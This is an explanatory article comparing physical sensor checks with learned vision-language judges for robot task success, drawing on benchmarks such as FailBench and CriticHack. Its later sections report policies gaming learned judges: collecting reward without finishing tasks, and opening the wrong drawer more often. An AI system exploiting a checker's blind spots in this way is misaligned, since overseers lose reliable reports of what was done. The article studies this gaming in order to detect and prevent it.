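# Checking robot task completion with physical measurements instead of learned judges

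## How a robot's finished task gets checked

Success detection in robotics means deciding whether a robot has carried out its instruction. A robot can go through every motion of packing a box and leave the box empty, so its movements alone can't show whether it succeeded. Instead, a person can look at the result, an instrument such as a scale can measure it, or an AI model can take in the video and return a yes or a no. AI models are doing more of this checking, but a robot can learn to get a yes from such a model without doing the task. Instruments are the older method, and the practical question is where they are cheap and reliable enough to catch the failures that models miss.

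A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images, other sensor readings and an instruction into movements. It is learned rather than written by hand. The AI company Anthropic describes one widespread type, the vision-language-action policy, as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to robot-arm motions. An attempt (a "rollout" or "episode" in robotics papers) is one run of a policy on one instruction, from start to stop. The success condition is the written statement of what must be true for an attempt to count as done.

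An instruction can rarely serve as a success condition as written. "Put the batteries in the left tote and leave the scissors" (a tote is an open warehouse bin) leaves unclear whether the attempt fails if the gripper nudges the scissors, or if a battery lands on the table and the arm picks it up again. Arkhangelskiy (2026) had to write rules for such cases in *PhAIL*, a benchmark in which a robot arm moved batteries, scissors, wooden spoons and towels from one bin to another. An item dropped on the table is a hard failure only if it is still there at the end. An item lost outside the workspace is always a hard failure, and so is a safety stop, but an attempt that runs out of time counts as unfinished. For the batteries, a workable condition is that once the arm has let go and stopped, every battery is in the left tote and the scissors are in the tote they started in.

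### What the verdict is for

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) distinguish four uses of a verdict in *FailBench*, a test of AI models as judges of robot video. It can be a reward in reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm makes the movements that led to a pass more likely. It can be a filter that selects the recorded attempts a policy learns to copy. It can be a score for choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a policy saved during training. While the robot is working, it can be a trigger that stops the arm or makes it try again.

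The effect of a wrong verdict depends on what the verdict is used for. When it triggers a retry, failing a finished task sends the arm back for batteries that are already in the tote, and passing an unfinished one sends out an order with items missing. Supervision can also make a robot perform worse, even when the supervisor is good. Anthropic found that a ready-made policy did worse with an AI model supervising it than on its own, although the best models closed most of the gap and helped on tasks that the policy could not do alone.

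### Why people no longer check everything

For years a person could check every attempt because there were so few. In the 13 robot-learning papers from 2023 to 2025 that Arkhangelskiy surveyed, robots usually made 10 to 20 attempts per condition.

Robots now do more tasks and run for longer. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for the research group Epoch AI, that warehouse picking was in commercial use at over 99% reliability, while assembly and most household work remained in the lab. They estimated that a package-sorting humanoid from the company Figure worked at about a quarter of a person's speed. On May 13, Figure's humanoids sorted packages for eight hours without human intervention, at roughly the human pace of three seconds a package, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full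 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). Some skills also carry over to new machines. π0.7, a policy that the start-up Physical Intelligence presented in April, folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a robot for which the company had collected no folding data. It failed to load an air fryer until a person coached it step by step, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

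Robots still struggle to handle objects. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which nine general-purpose AI models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code. All nine got full marks for steering it through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the rack in 90 dishwasher trials.

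Robots now make more attempts than people can label. A sorting station that handles one package every three seconds without pausing gets through 9,600 in eight hours, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 27 hours. Research has the same problem on a smaller scale. Navasardyan and colleagues note that a single learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts. Comparing two policies also takes more attempts than researchers used to run. Arkhangelskiy calculates that an ordinary pass/fail test needs 600 to 1,500 paired attempts per object to detect a difference of five percentage points.

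### Three ways to check the batteries

A learned judge is a trained model that decides from images or video, usually together with the instruction, whether or how far an attempt succeeded. Most are vision-language models, which take images and text together. They are convenient because the instruction is part of the input, so the same judge can be used when the task changes from scissors to spoons. However, they can use only what the camera recorded, and sometimes they receive very little of it. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nearly all the vision-language models they tested a single final frame and a yes/no question. Such a frame does not show a battery hidden under another battery, or that scissors came out of the tote and went back in before the end. Guan and colleagues also measured one blind spot in simulation, using a robot arm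 that held a cube over a tray without letting go. Their judge passed 0 of 160 attempts when the cube was above the tray's rim, but 148 of 160 when the cube was lowered behind the rim, where the front camera could not show the gap underneath.

A physical measurement is a reading of a quantity such as mass, force, position or electrical contact, which a fixed rule turns into a verdict. For the batteries, a scale could sit under each tote. If there are four batteries of 23 grams each, the rule might require the left tote to end up 92 grams heavier and the starting tote 92 grams lighter, give or take a few grams, with the arm clear of both. The scales would register batteries even if they were hidden from view. If scissors left with the batteries, the starting tote would lose more than the expected 92 grams. But the scales measure only mass, so a different object of 92 grams would satisfy the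 same rule, and scissors that the arm lifted out and put back would not affect the final readings. Somebody also has to write a new rule whenever the instruction changes.

Robot researchers have long built instrumented environments, in which sensors on objects or fixtures measure their state. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) lists earlier projects that put objects on scales, fixed motion sensors to door handles, or attached markers for a camera system to track. According to the paper, such projects remained rare because the sensors take time and money to install for each task, and nobody has a good way to attach them to food, sand or every part of a cloth.

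A human inspector can move the batteries in a tote aside to count them, and can judge whether nudging the scissors violates an instruction to leave them. In Arkhangelskiy's benchmark, the operator did not know which policy was running, counted the items in both bins afterwards, and noted any that were missing. The benchmark treated this count as the truth. A reviewer then watched video of about 42% of the attempts to time each placement, which Arkhangelskiy plans to do with hardware sensors in future releases. An inspector who arrives at the end misses what happened earlier, such as how hard the gripper squeezed, and one who works only from video also misses whatever the camera did not capture.

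*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 checking methods, compares them by how cheap, early and frequent their verdicts are and by how much a high score reveals about the task. Across the survey, a high score reveals less as verdicts become cheaper, earlier and more frequent. People are credible but expensive. Learned judges are cheap, but their reliability depends on how well they handle footage unlike their training data. Fixed rules are cheap to repeat and can be very credible if the information they need is available and the rule captures the task. A simulator already has that information because it tracks every object's position, and the survey lists true/false checks on the final state as a simulation-only method. On a real workbench, sensors have to supply the information. Most of the cost then comes from fitting the sensors and writing the rule before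 the first attempt, and each further verdict costs almost nothing.

### Counting the mistakes

A check can be wrong in two ways. A false pass counts a failed attempt as a success, and a false fail counts a successful attempt as a failure. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at the battery task, a learned judge marks each one as a success or a failure, and a person carefully checks what really happened.

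| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 36 | 4 (false fails) | 40 |
| Really failed | 18 (false passes) | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the check passes, here 36 of 40, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of true failures that it rejects, here 42 of 60, or 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.80. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.78, but it can overrate a useless check. Rejecting every attempt here would give a plain accuracy of 0.60 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason, and the best of the 13 models they tested reached 0.77.

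Anyone who trains on the passed attempts needs to know what share of them were really failures, and none of these figures gives it. Here it is 18 of 54, or a third. The share rises when the policy succeeds less often. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 10 true successes in 100, the judge would pass 9 good attempts and 27 bad ones. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) simulated two tasks, shifting the objects and varying their friction to provoke failures. It used a crude automatic success flag based on the robot's own joint readings. Among 500 attempts that the flag passed on each task, 238 of the cube handovers and 159 of the peg insertions had failed.

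Whoever sets up a judge can often reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. *VLAW* (2026), which uses a learned simulator to help improve a policy, reports that a vision-language model passed too many failures when asked a plain yes/no question. *VLAW* therefore accepts an attempt only when the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false passes on 40 hand-labelled attempts. A stricter threshold usually causes more false fails, but for training that trade-off is mostly worthwhile.

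### Why training makes a false pass worse

In a one-off test, false passes distort a number, and arithmetic can undo the distortion. If a check with known sensitivity and specificity passes a share *q* of the attempts, the estimated true success rate is

(*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the table, this gives (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40, which is the real rate. The correction works only if 0.90 and 0.70 are both accurate for those attempts.

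Training offers no such remedy, because the policy learns to repeat whatever passed. If the gripper was still holding the last battery below the tote's rim in most of the 18 false passes, then up to a third of the 54 passed attempts would teach the policy to do the same. The policy would then do this more often, the judge would pass it again, and the next round of examples would contain still more of it. As Bedi points out, the policy cannot detect that the behaviour it imitates ended badly. A false fail does less damage, because it removes a good example when other good examples of the same task usually remain.

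Lin and colleagues tested this difference on a simple task in which an arm had to reach a target point. They flipped some correct rewards at random, from fail to pass in one set of runs and from pass to fail in another. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as more of its failures were rewarded. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a similar result for rewards based on vision-language models: an agent learned more slowly with false passes in its reward than with no reward for following instructions. False fails can still do harm, because if a check rejects every instance of one correct method, the policy will not learn that method from the check.

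A measure tends to stop tracking the goal once a policy is trained or selected to score well on it. This general danger is called Goodhart pressure, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Selection alone can cause it, because an engineer who keeps whichever of 20 checkpoints has the highest pass rate favours those that do the task best but also those that benefit most from the judge's mistakes. In robots, the effect can be hard to notice when the policy is also improving at the task. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained against a visual judge opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often.

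### Checks that stay outside

A held-out check is one whose results are used neither to train the policy nor to choose between versions of it. Luo and colleagues used one when they counted opened drawers from the simulator's record of the joints and contacts, which the visual judge never received. Without it, they would have had only the judge's rising scores, which could mean either that the policy had improved or that it had learned to exploit the judge's errors. More scores from the same judge cannot distinguish these cases, but even a somewhat less accurate check can if it has stayed out of training and its errors have different causes. A scale under the tote is a good candidate to use alongside a camera-based judge, since poor lighting does not change a battery's mass. The scale loses that advantage if its readings become the reward, because the policy can then learn to raise them by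 pressing the gripper down on the tote.

A check's accuracy can change during training even when the check is not used for training. Guan and colleagues trained a simulated policy only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, and recorded a learned judge's verdicts without using them. Compared with an untrained version, success rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, and attempts in which the judge passed a cube still in the gripper fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of the total. But the judge passed 50.0% of the remaining failures with the cube still in the gripper, up from 31.1%. More of these failures now had the cube below the rim. The judge had not changed and the policy had not learned to fool it, but a specificity figure from the start of training would have been too high by the end. Anyone relying on a held-out check therefore has to measure its accuracy again on the failures that the current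 policy makes.

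## How accurate learned visual judges are

To build a learned judge, an engineer gives a vision-language model the instruction and frames from the recording, then asks whether the robot carried out the instruction. *VLAW* reduces each attempt to 16 frames. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, used ten from the main camera plus the last frame from any other camera. The model can answer in words, but it also computes a probability for each word it might write next, so the engineer can set a minimum probability of "yes" for a pass. Other judges give a score. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two models to rate attempts from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

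Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, posed success detection as visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture or video. They turned each task into a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" and trained Flamingo, an early vision-language model, on clips that people had labelled. They compared it with six conventional classifiers, one for each of six tasks in which a robot arm inserted or removed gears. With the usual camera, the classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 97% to 99%, against 94% to 96% for Flamingo on insertion and 82% to 87% on removal. With a camera on the other side of the basket, the classifiers lost between 11.5 and 48.3 points, while Flamingo lost between 4.0 and 7.8. The general model was a little worse in a fixed set-up and much more reliable when the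 set-up changed. (AutoEval, a system for testing policies automatically, still uses classifiers built for single tasks.)

New instructions were harder for Flamingo than new camera angles. In a simulated house, its balanced accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 59%, compared with about 88% for people. Without training on labelled clips, it did little better than guessing.

### FailBench

Newer models can judge robot video without such training, and in September 2026 Navasardyan and colleagues measured how well they do it. Their benchmark contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation. About three quarters of the 1,176 failures were unplanned. The rest were staged or made by altering recordings of successful attempts. They tested 13 models: six general-purpose models, two trained for robot work in general, and five trained specifically to detect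 robot failures. Each model received the instruction and either the video or 32 frames from it, and answered yes or no.

The top mean balanced accuracy, 0.77, belonged to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B followed at 0.75 and OpenAI's older GPT-4o at 0.69, while the weakest model did no better than guessing. These averages hide large differences between collections, as six of the 14 show:

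| What the robots did | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks, with staged failures | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Moving items between bins (Arkhangelskiy's benchmark) | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 139 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 15 kinds of skill, with a person steering the arm | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
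| Assembly and disassembly on a test board | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The score of 0.89 for moving items between bins is encouraging for jobs like the battery task, but it is based on little evidence. Only 13 of those 80 attempts succeeded, so changing the verdict on one of those 13 would change the score by almost 0.04. Of the 67 failures, 61 ran out of time, which probably left items visibly unmoved.

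The benchmark's samples are also more clear-cut than the attempts a robot makes in daily use. Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of the samples by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or unclear. They also left out attempts that the original graders of several collections had marked as borderline. The scores would probably be lower with those attempts included.

### Specialised judges

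In FailBench, all five models trained on robot failures scored below the general models they started from, given the same prompt and frames. Two of the gaps were negligible, but one failure-trained version of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL 8B scored 0.587, compared with 0.675 for the original. Guardian, the best of the five, beat its starting model on the two collections that its developers had released. On the other eleven collections with both successes and failures, it scored 0.596 and its starting model scored 0.639.

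A published accuracy figure can hide this weakness. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy for their specialised model on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues drew 60 attempts from the same collection, half of them successes, the model judged 58 to be failures, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.53. A buyer should therefore ask for separate sensitivity and specificity figures, and for results on footage from a different source.

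Chen found that specialised training helps on familiar footage. RoboJev-27B was trained on 52,598 recorded episodes, including some from a low-cost arm called the SO-101. On 268 other attempts by SO-101 arms, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%, against 88.1% for the model it started from. On 459 attempts from labs and robots that were not in its robot training data, it scored 78.2% and the starting model scored 79.4%. Extra training can be worthwhile for a robot that keeps the same cameras and surroundings, but the benefit may not carry over to another lab.

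### Contact and unclear evidence

The assembly board was the hardest of FailBench's collections of real attempts. Models averaged 0.52 on it, and none exceeded 0.60 in the main comparison. In later runs, Gemma 4 scored 0.61 on the full picture and 0.65 when the researchers blacked out everything except the relevant region. Judges with such scores are of little use for choosing training examples, because if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60 and half of all attempts succeed, 40% of the attempts it passes are failures.

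Navasardyan and colleagues also looked through a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol. They concentrated on Gemma 4 because they could read its written reasoning. The models mostly caught wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. They mostly missed failures that depended on a physical detail, such as gripper jaws that closed on nothing or a grasp that slipped.

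When the evidence was unclear, Gemma 4 tended to pass the attempt. In one attempt, the gripper never closed on some grapes. They appeared to be between the jaws from one camera, and the model passed the attempt although two other views showed them on the table. It also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had carried it to the hole but turned it only halfway. Sometimes it made mistakes even when the evidence was clear. After an apple fell from the gripper on its way to a bowl, the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the empty bowl. Gemma 4 wrote more on average before a wrong answer (1,868 characters) than before a right one (1,464), so too little reasoning does not explain these mistakes.

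Learned visual judges make mistakes partly because the decisive detail can be tiny. In an image of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Flash look at four frames, mark the region that would settle the outcome, and then judge the video cropped to that region. Cropping raised its mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. Balanced accuracy rose almost 11 points on one simulated collection, fell 4.5 points on the bin-picking attempts, and reached only 0.59 on assembly.

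Majority voting brought a similar gain. A vote among the three strongest models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, even though the models made fairly different mistakes, which suggested that they might correct one another. Voting cost about three times as much and scored 0.55 on assembly.

Neither method adds information that the cameras missed. Four of the 14 collections include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only images and instructions, so the study did not measure how much a contact signal would improve the verdicts on assembly.

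### Scores, wording and thresholds

Judges that give a score instead of a yes or no also make these errors. Lee and colleagues had 22 models score 2,831 real-robot attempts from 1 to 5, and compared their scores with human-verified ones. Their own RoboReward 8B came first, with an average error of 0.67 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data, came eleventh with 0.91. A one-point error can mean that an attempt that missed a minor requirement is scored as a complete success.

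RoboReward 8B is also one of the five specialised models that did worse than their starting models in FailBench. A likely reason the results differ is that Lee and colleagues made much of their test set the same way as their training data, by pairing successful recordings with a different instruction or cutting them short.

Some of the errors would be obvious to a person. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer shut, but only 2 to a robot that pulled the drawer open. It also gave 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down there. Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe the videos. It correctly identified the box, the handle and the cans in the background, but it described the gripper grasping the handle in the attempt that missed. Its description of the successful attempt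 ended before the drawer opened.

The score can also change when only the wording of the instruction changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, took 2,390 attempts from Lee and colleagues' test set and wrote about nine equivalent instructions for each. They counted a contradiction when the same attempt scored 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. For example, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" could produce opposite scores for the same video.

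Results were generally worst when the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the desired end state. With these rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores to 61% of the attempts, GPT-5.1 to 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16%. These figures count an attempt if any two of its wordings got contradictory scores. A single rewording reversed the original verdict less often, 26% of the time for Gemini, 10% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for Claude. The two RoboReward models gave contradictory scores to only 9% and 11% of the attempts, though these attempts resembled their training data.

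Within two model families, Jeung and colleagues found that larger models tended to give contradictory scores more often. Averaging the scores from several wordings of an instruction reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them, and each extra wording requires another query. Training worked better. Penalising Qwen3-VL 4B for scoring equivalent instructions differently cut its contradictions from 20% to 6%. But consistent scores can still be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most consistent general model when only synonyms changed, yet its scores were off by a full point on average.

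A judge's verdict can vary even when the query stays the same. Guan and colleagues repeated 30 queries verbatim to each of two judges, and got the same verdict on 27 with Claude Opus 5.5 and on 28 with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anyone comparing two policies should at least settle the wording of the query beforehand, and should not read much into a difference of a few attempts.

A tendency to pass failures is easier to correct, and *VLAW* reduced it with a threshold of 0.8. Of the 40 hand-labelled attempts, 22 were successes and 18 were failures. With the plain yes/no answer, the judge passed 15 of the successes and 8 of the failures, a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.56. The threshold removed many of the 8 false passes, but it could not have corrected any of the 7 false fails, because it only turns passes into fails.

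The right threshold also depends on the footage. Chen compared RoboJev-27B's success probabilities with actual success rates and found an average gap of 3 percentage points on the familiar arm and 15 in unfamiliar labs. A threshold of 0.8 that works on one robot may therefore be too strict or too lenient on another, so the engineer has to reset it using labelled attempts from the new robot.

### Newer models

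Companies have released stronger models than those in FailBench, and researchers had tried several as judges by November 2026. Chen gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra four frames from each of the 268 SO-101 attempts, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3%. These attempts come from the same source as FailBench's stacking, inserting, clipping and folding collection, on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and Gemma 4 scored 78%. The samples differ because FailBench used only attempts by the most successful policy, whose failures may be harder to see, and included robots with two arms. Even so, a gap of at least 15 points suggests real progress.

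Some of that progress extends to insertion. GPT-6 Astra and the related GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3% when judging 80 attempts to put a ring on a peg or unclip a cable. A camera-based judge can apparently tell whether one part has been fitted onto another if the finished state is easy to see. None of these newer studies reports results on FailBench's assembly board, so it is unknown whether the latest models can judge finer contact.

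Unfamiliar and unclear footage remains a problem. On the 459 attempts from other labs, GPT-6 Astra separated successes from failures slightly less well than RoboJev-27B, although it also received fewer frames. Chen also collected 200 videos that robot owners had shared publicly. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were right on 93% to 94% of the 135 with a clear outcome. The person labelling the other 65 could not tell from the video whether the robot had succeeded, so the models could not be scored on them. A judge will still give verdicts on such videos unless it has a way to decline.

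Newer models sometimes reject an attempt when its outcome is unclear. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of the interfaces through which AI agents control robots, used GPT-6 Astra to judge finished tasks from the last images from every camera. On 23 tasks whose outcome was visible in those images, it confirmed 95.4% of one agent's true completions and 98.7% of another's. On six others, including playing a tune and identifying an acid, the outcome was hard to see, and it rejected many true completions. Not all judges therefore share Gemma 4's bias towards success, and a user has to measure which way a particular model and prompt err. Some models also abstain, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on 134 of 2,400 questions in one test by Guan and colleagues, so the checking procedure needs a rule for attempts that get no verdict.

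### When a judge is good enough

Learned judges accept any written instruction, need no sensors on the objects, and can judge old recordings. They are also fast and inexpensive to run. RoboJev-27B takes about a quarter of a second per attempt, and Chen puts the computing cost at 19 cents per 1,000 attempts, excluding the cost of preparing the video and running the service.

A judge is a reasonable choice for a task if a success and the failure that would look most like it differ in which object moved or where it ended up. The frames the judge receives must also show that difference clearly from at least one camera when the attempt ends. For example, a judge could reasonably check whether a battery is in the left tote or the starting tote, provided that nothing covers the battery.

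A learned judge alone is a poor choice when success depends on whether two parts touch, a peg is fully seated, or a grip is secure. It is also a poor choice when the gripper may still be holding the object, something hides the result, or the deciding event may fall between frames. These cases need a sensor, a better camera view, or a person who can handle the object. Even for a suitable task, the user should label some attempts from the actual robot, including near misses, before relying on the judge's verdicts.

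## What happens when a robot is trained against a learned judge

A judge that is accurate on recorded attempts can still be unsafe to train against, because training changes the attempts. Some policies receive more and more reward without ever doing the task. Others get better at the task but also become more prone to one particular failure.

### Reward without success

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to put a nut on a peg, with a ready-made vision-language model as the only source of reward. The model often judged the task complete while the arm was still picking up the nut. Over several hundred thousand training steps, the policy collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

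*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same problem across 40 tasks, six of them on a real robot. Each policy started with random movements and learned only from a judge's estimates of its progress. After training, the paper compared perceived success, based on the highest progress the judge reported during an attempt, with true success. If perceived success was high and true success was low, the policy had learned to exploit the judge. If both were low, the judge had usually recognised the failures, but its scores had given the policy too little guidance.

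With OpenAI's GPT-5 and two of Google's Gemini models as judges, most failures came from policies exploiting the judge's errors. Policies trained with GPT-5 reached at least 50% success on seven tasks, and those trained with Gemini did so on five. Policies trained with SOLE-R1, a judge that Schroeder and colleagues trained for this purpose, did so on 24, and most of their failures came from too little guidance. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand. In 42% of the failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1, the main error was detecting a success that had not happened. The general models sometimes mistook an object hidden from the camera for a lifted one, or a gripper close to an object for a grasp. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to exploit.

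In both studies, true success stayed low, so measuring it was enough to reveal the problem. The same measurement can miss the problem when true success also rises.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the drawer experiment from *CriticHack*, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It was a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer did not open that far and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. The drawer positions recorded by the simulator determined the outcome. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

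The main judge was Robometer, which takes eight frames and the instruction and estimates the probability of success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, built it from a small open-weight vision-language model and more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot. They trained it to estimate progress in each frame, to detect success, and to choose which of two recordings better follows an instruction. For the comparisons, they paired successes with failures, played parts of successful recordings backwards, and paired recordings of different tasks. They assigned no progress to a recording paired with another task's instruction, however well the robot had performed its own task, so that the reward would depend on the instruction.

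Luo and colleagues trained copies of the starting policy with different rewards. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and they tested the results on the same 512 starting conditions. As a control, they rewarded some copies for how far the middle drawer had actually opened, up to 54 mm. The changes are in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
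| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Measured opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase under the measured reward is small enough to be chance. The 9.2-point difference between Robometer and the measured reward is too large to be chance (95% interval about 5 to 13 points). Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, and three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. The policy, the task and the training method were the same, so the judge's scores must have caused the difference.

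The published recipe combines Robometer's progress estimates with a penalty for each step, and counts an attempt as finished once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures reached that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The recipe therefore rewarded choosing the wrong object more reliably than completing the task.

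Success rose by 10.0 points over all eight Robometer runs, but 5.1 of those points came from attempts that opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further out. With the measured reward, success rose by 14.5 points, and 10.8 of those came from attempts without that side effect. A success condition that checks only the middle drawer would not show this difference.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. They made 120 attempts with the starting policy and 120 with each group of trained policies. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer training, but only to 10.0% with the measured reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the measured reward. Counting only successes would show that Robometer training increased them from 13 to 21, but would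 miss the increase in wrong-drawer attempts from 10 to 29. The difference between the two rewards' wrong-object rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, but it is in the same direction as in simulation.

### Why both outcomes become more common

A simple model of training explains most of this result. Suppose that training raises the judge's average score but penalises the policy for drifting away from how it started. Let *p*₀(*i*) be the starting policy's probability of producing attempt *i*, *p*(*i*) the trained policy's probability, and *r*(*i*) the judge's score. Training then maximises

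Σ *p*(*i*) *r*(*i*) − β Σ *p*(*i*) log[*p*(*i*) / *p*₀(*i*)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities have not changed and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much drifting costs. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities' total at 1, gives

*p*(*i*) = *p*₀(*i*) exp(*r*(*i*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the total 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every attempt by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales.

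To find what happens to a whole group of attempts, such as the wrong-object failures, average exp(*r*/β) over the group and divide by the average over all attempts. With a large β, which means gentle training, exp(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β. The group's share of attempts then changes by a factor of about

1 + (group's mean score − overall mean score) / β.

A group becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. It does not have to score higher than the successes.

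On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The mean for all other failures must therefore have been about 0.18. The table below applies the formula with β = 0.6. Its results are approximate because it treats every attempt as having its group's mean score.

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | exp(score/0.6) | Share × weight | Share after |
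|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 2.91 | 0.500 | 27.5% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 2.76 | 0.390 | 21.5% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.927 | 51.0% |

This value of β makes success rise by about as much as it did in the experiment, so only the wrong-object figure tests the formula. The formula predicts that this figure will rise by 7.4 points, and the measured rise was 10.9. Luo and colleagues made a better calculation using each attempt's own score. It predicted a rise of 7.2 points over all eight runs, where the measured rise was 10.2. Both calculations underestimate the rise. The formula can only change how common existing behaviours are, whereas real training also produces new ones. The training method also limited the size of each update instead of applying exactly this penalty.

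The table also shows that the judge barely favoured the right drawer over the wrong one. The number of successes per wrong-object failure rose only from 1.22 before training to 1.28 after it, because a difference of 0.03 in mean score hardly affects the weights. Nearly all the training pressure was against attempts that opened neither drawer. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared individual attempts before and after training. In five Robometer runs that started from a different policy, 302 of the attempts that had opened neither drawer became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

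Stronger training can lower the success rate. With a small β, the weights depend mostly on the highest scores, so the outcome with most of those scores comes to dominate. Luo and colleagues showed this with a policy that turns random noise into movements. They froze the policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one run, the mean Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. With the true reward, the same method reached 54 successes, so the right behaviour was available among those inputs.

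### How a good average hides the problem

Before training, Robometer had looked like a good judge. Luo and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850.

Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were of other kinds. The AUROC was 0.539 for successes against the first group and 0.914 for successes against the second. The overall figure is the average of these two, weighted by the number of failures:

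(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Robometer therefore did little better than guessing on the wrong-object failures that training made more common. There were nearly five times as many other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to reject. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Balanced accuracy can hide the problem in the same way, because specificity also pools all kinds of failure.

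Luo and colleagues rescored a larger set of attempts with different instructions to find out what affected Robometer's scores. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell to about 0.01, so Robometer did distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one, at 0.75 against 0.60. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin. Subtracting the score for the wrong drawer's instruction from the score for the right one did not help, as wrong-object failures then ranked above successes.

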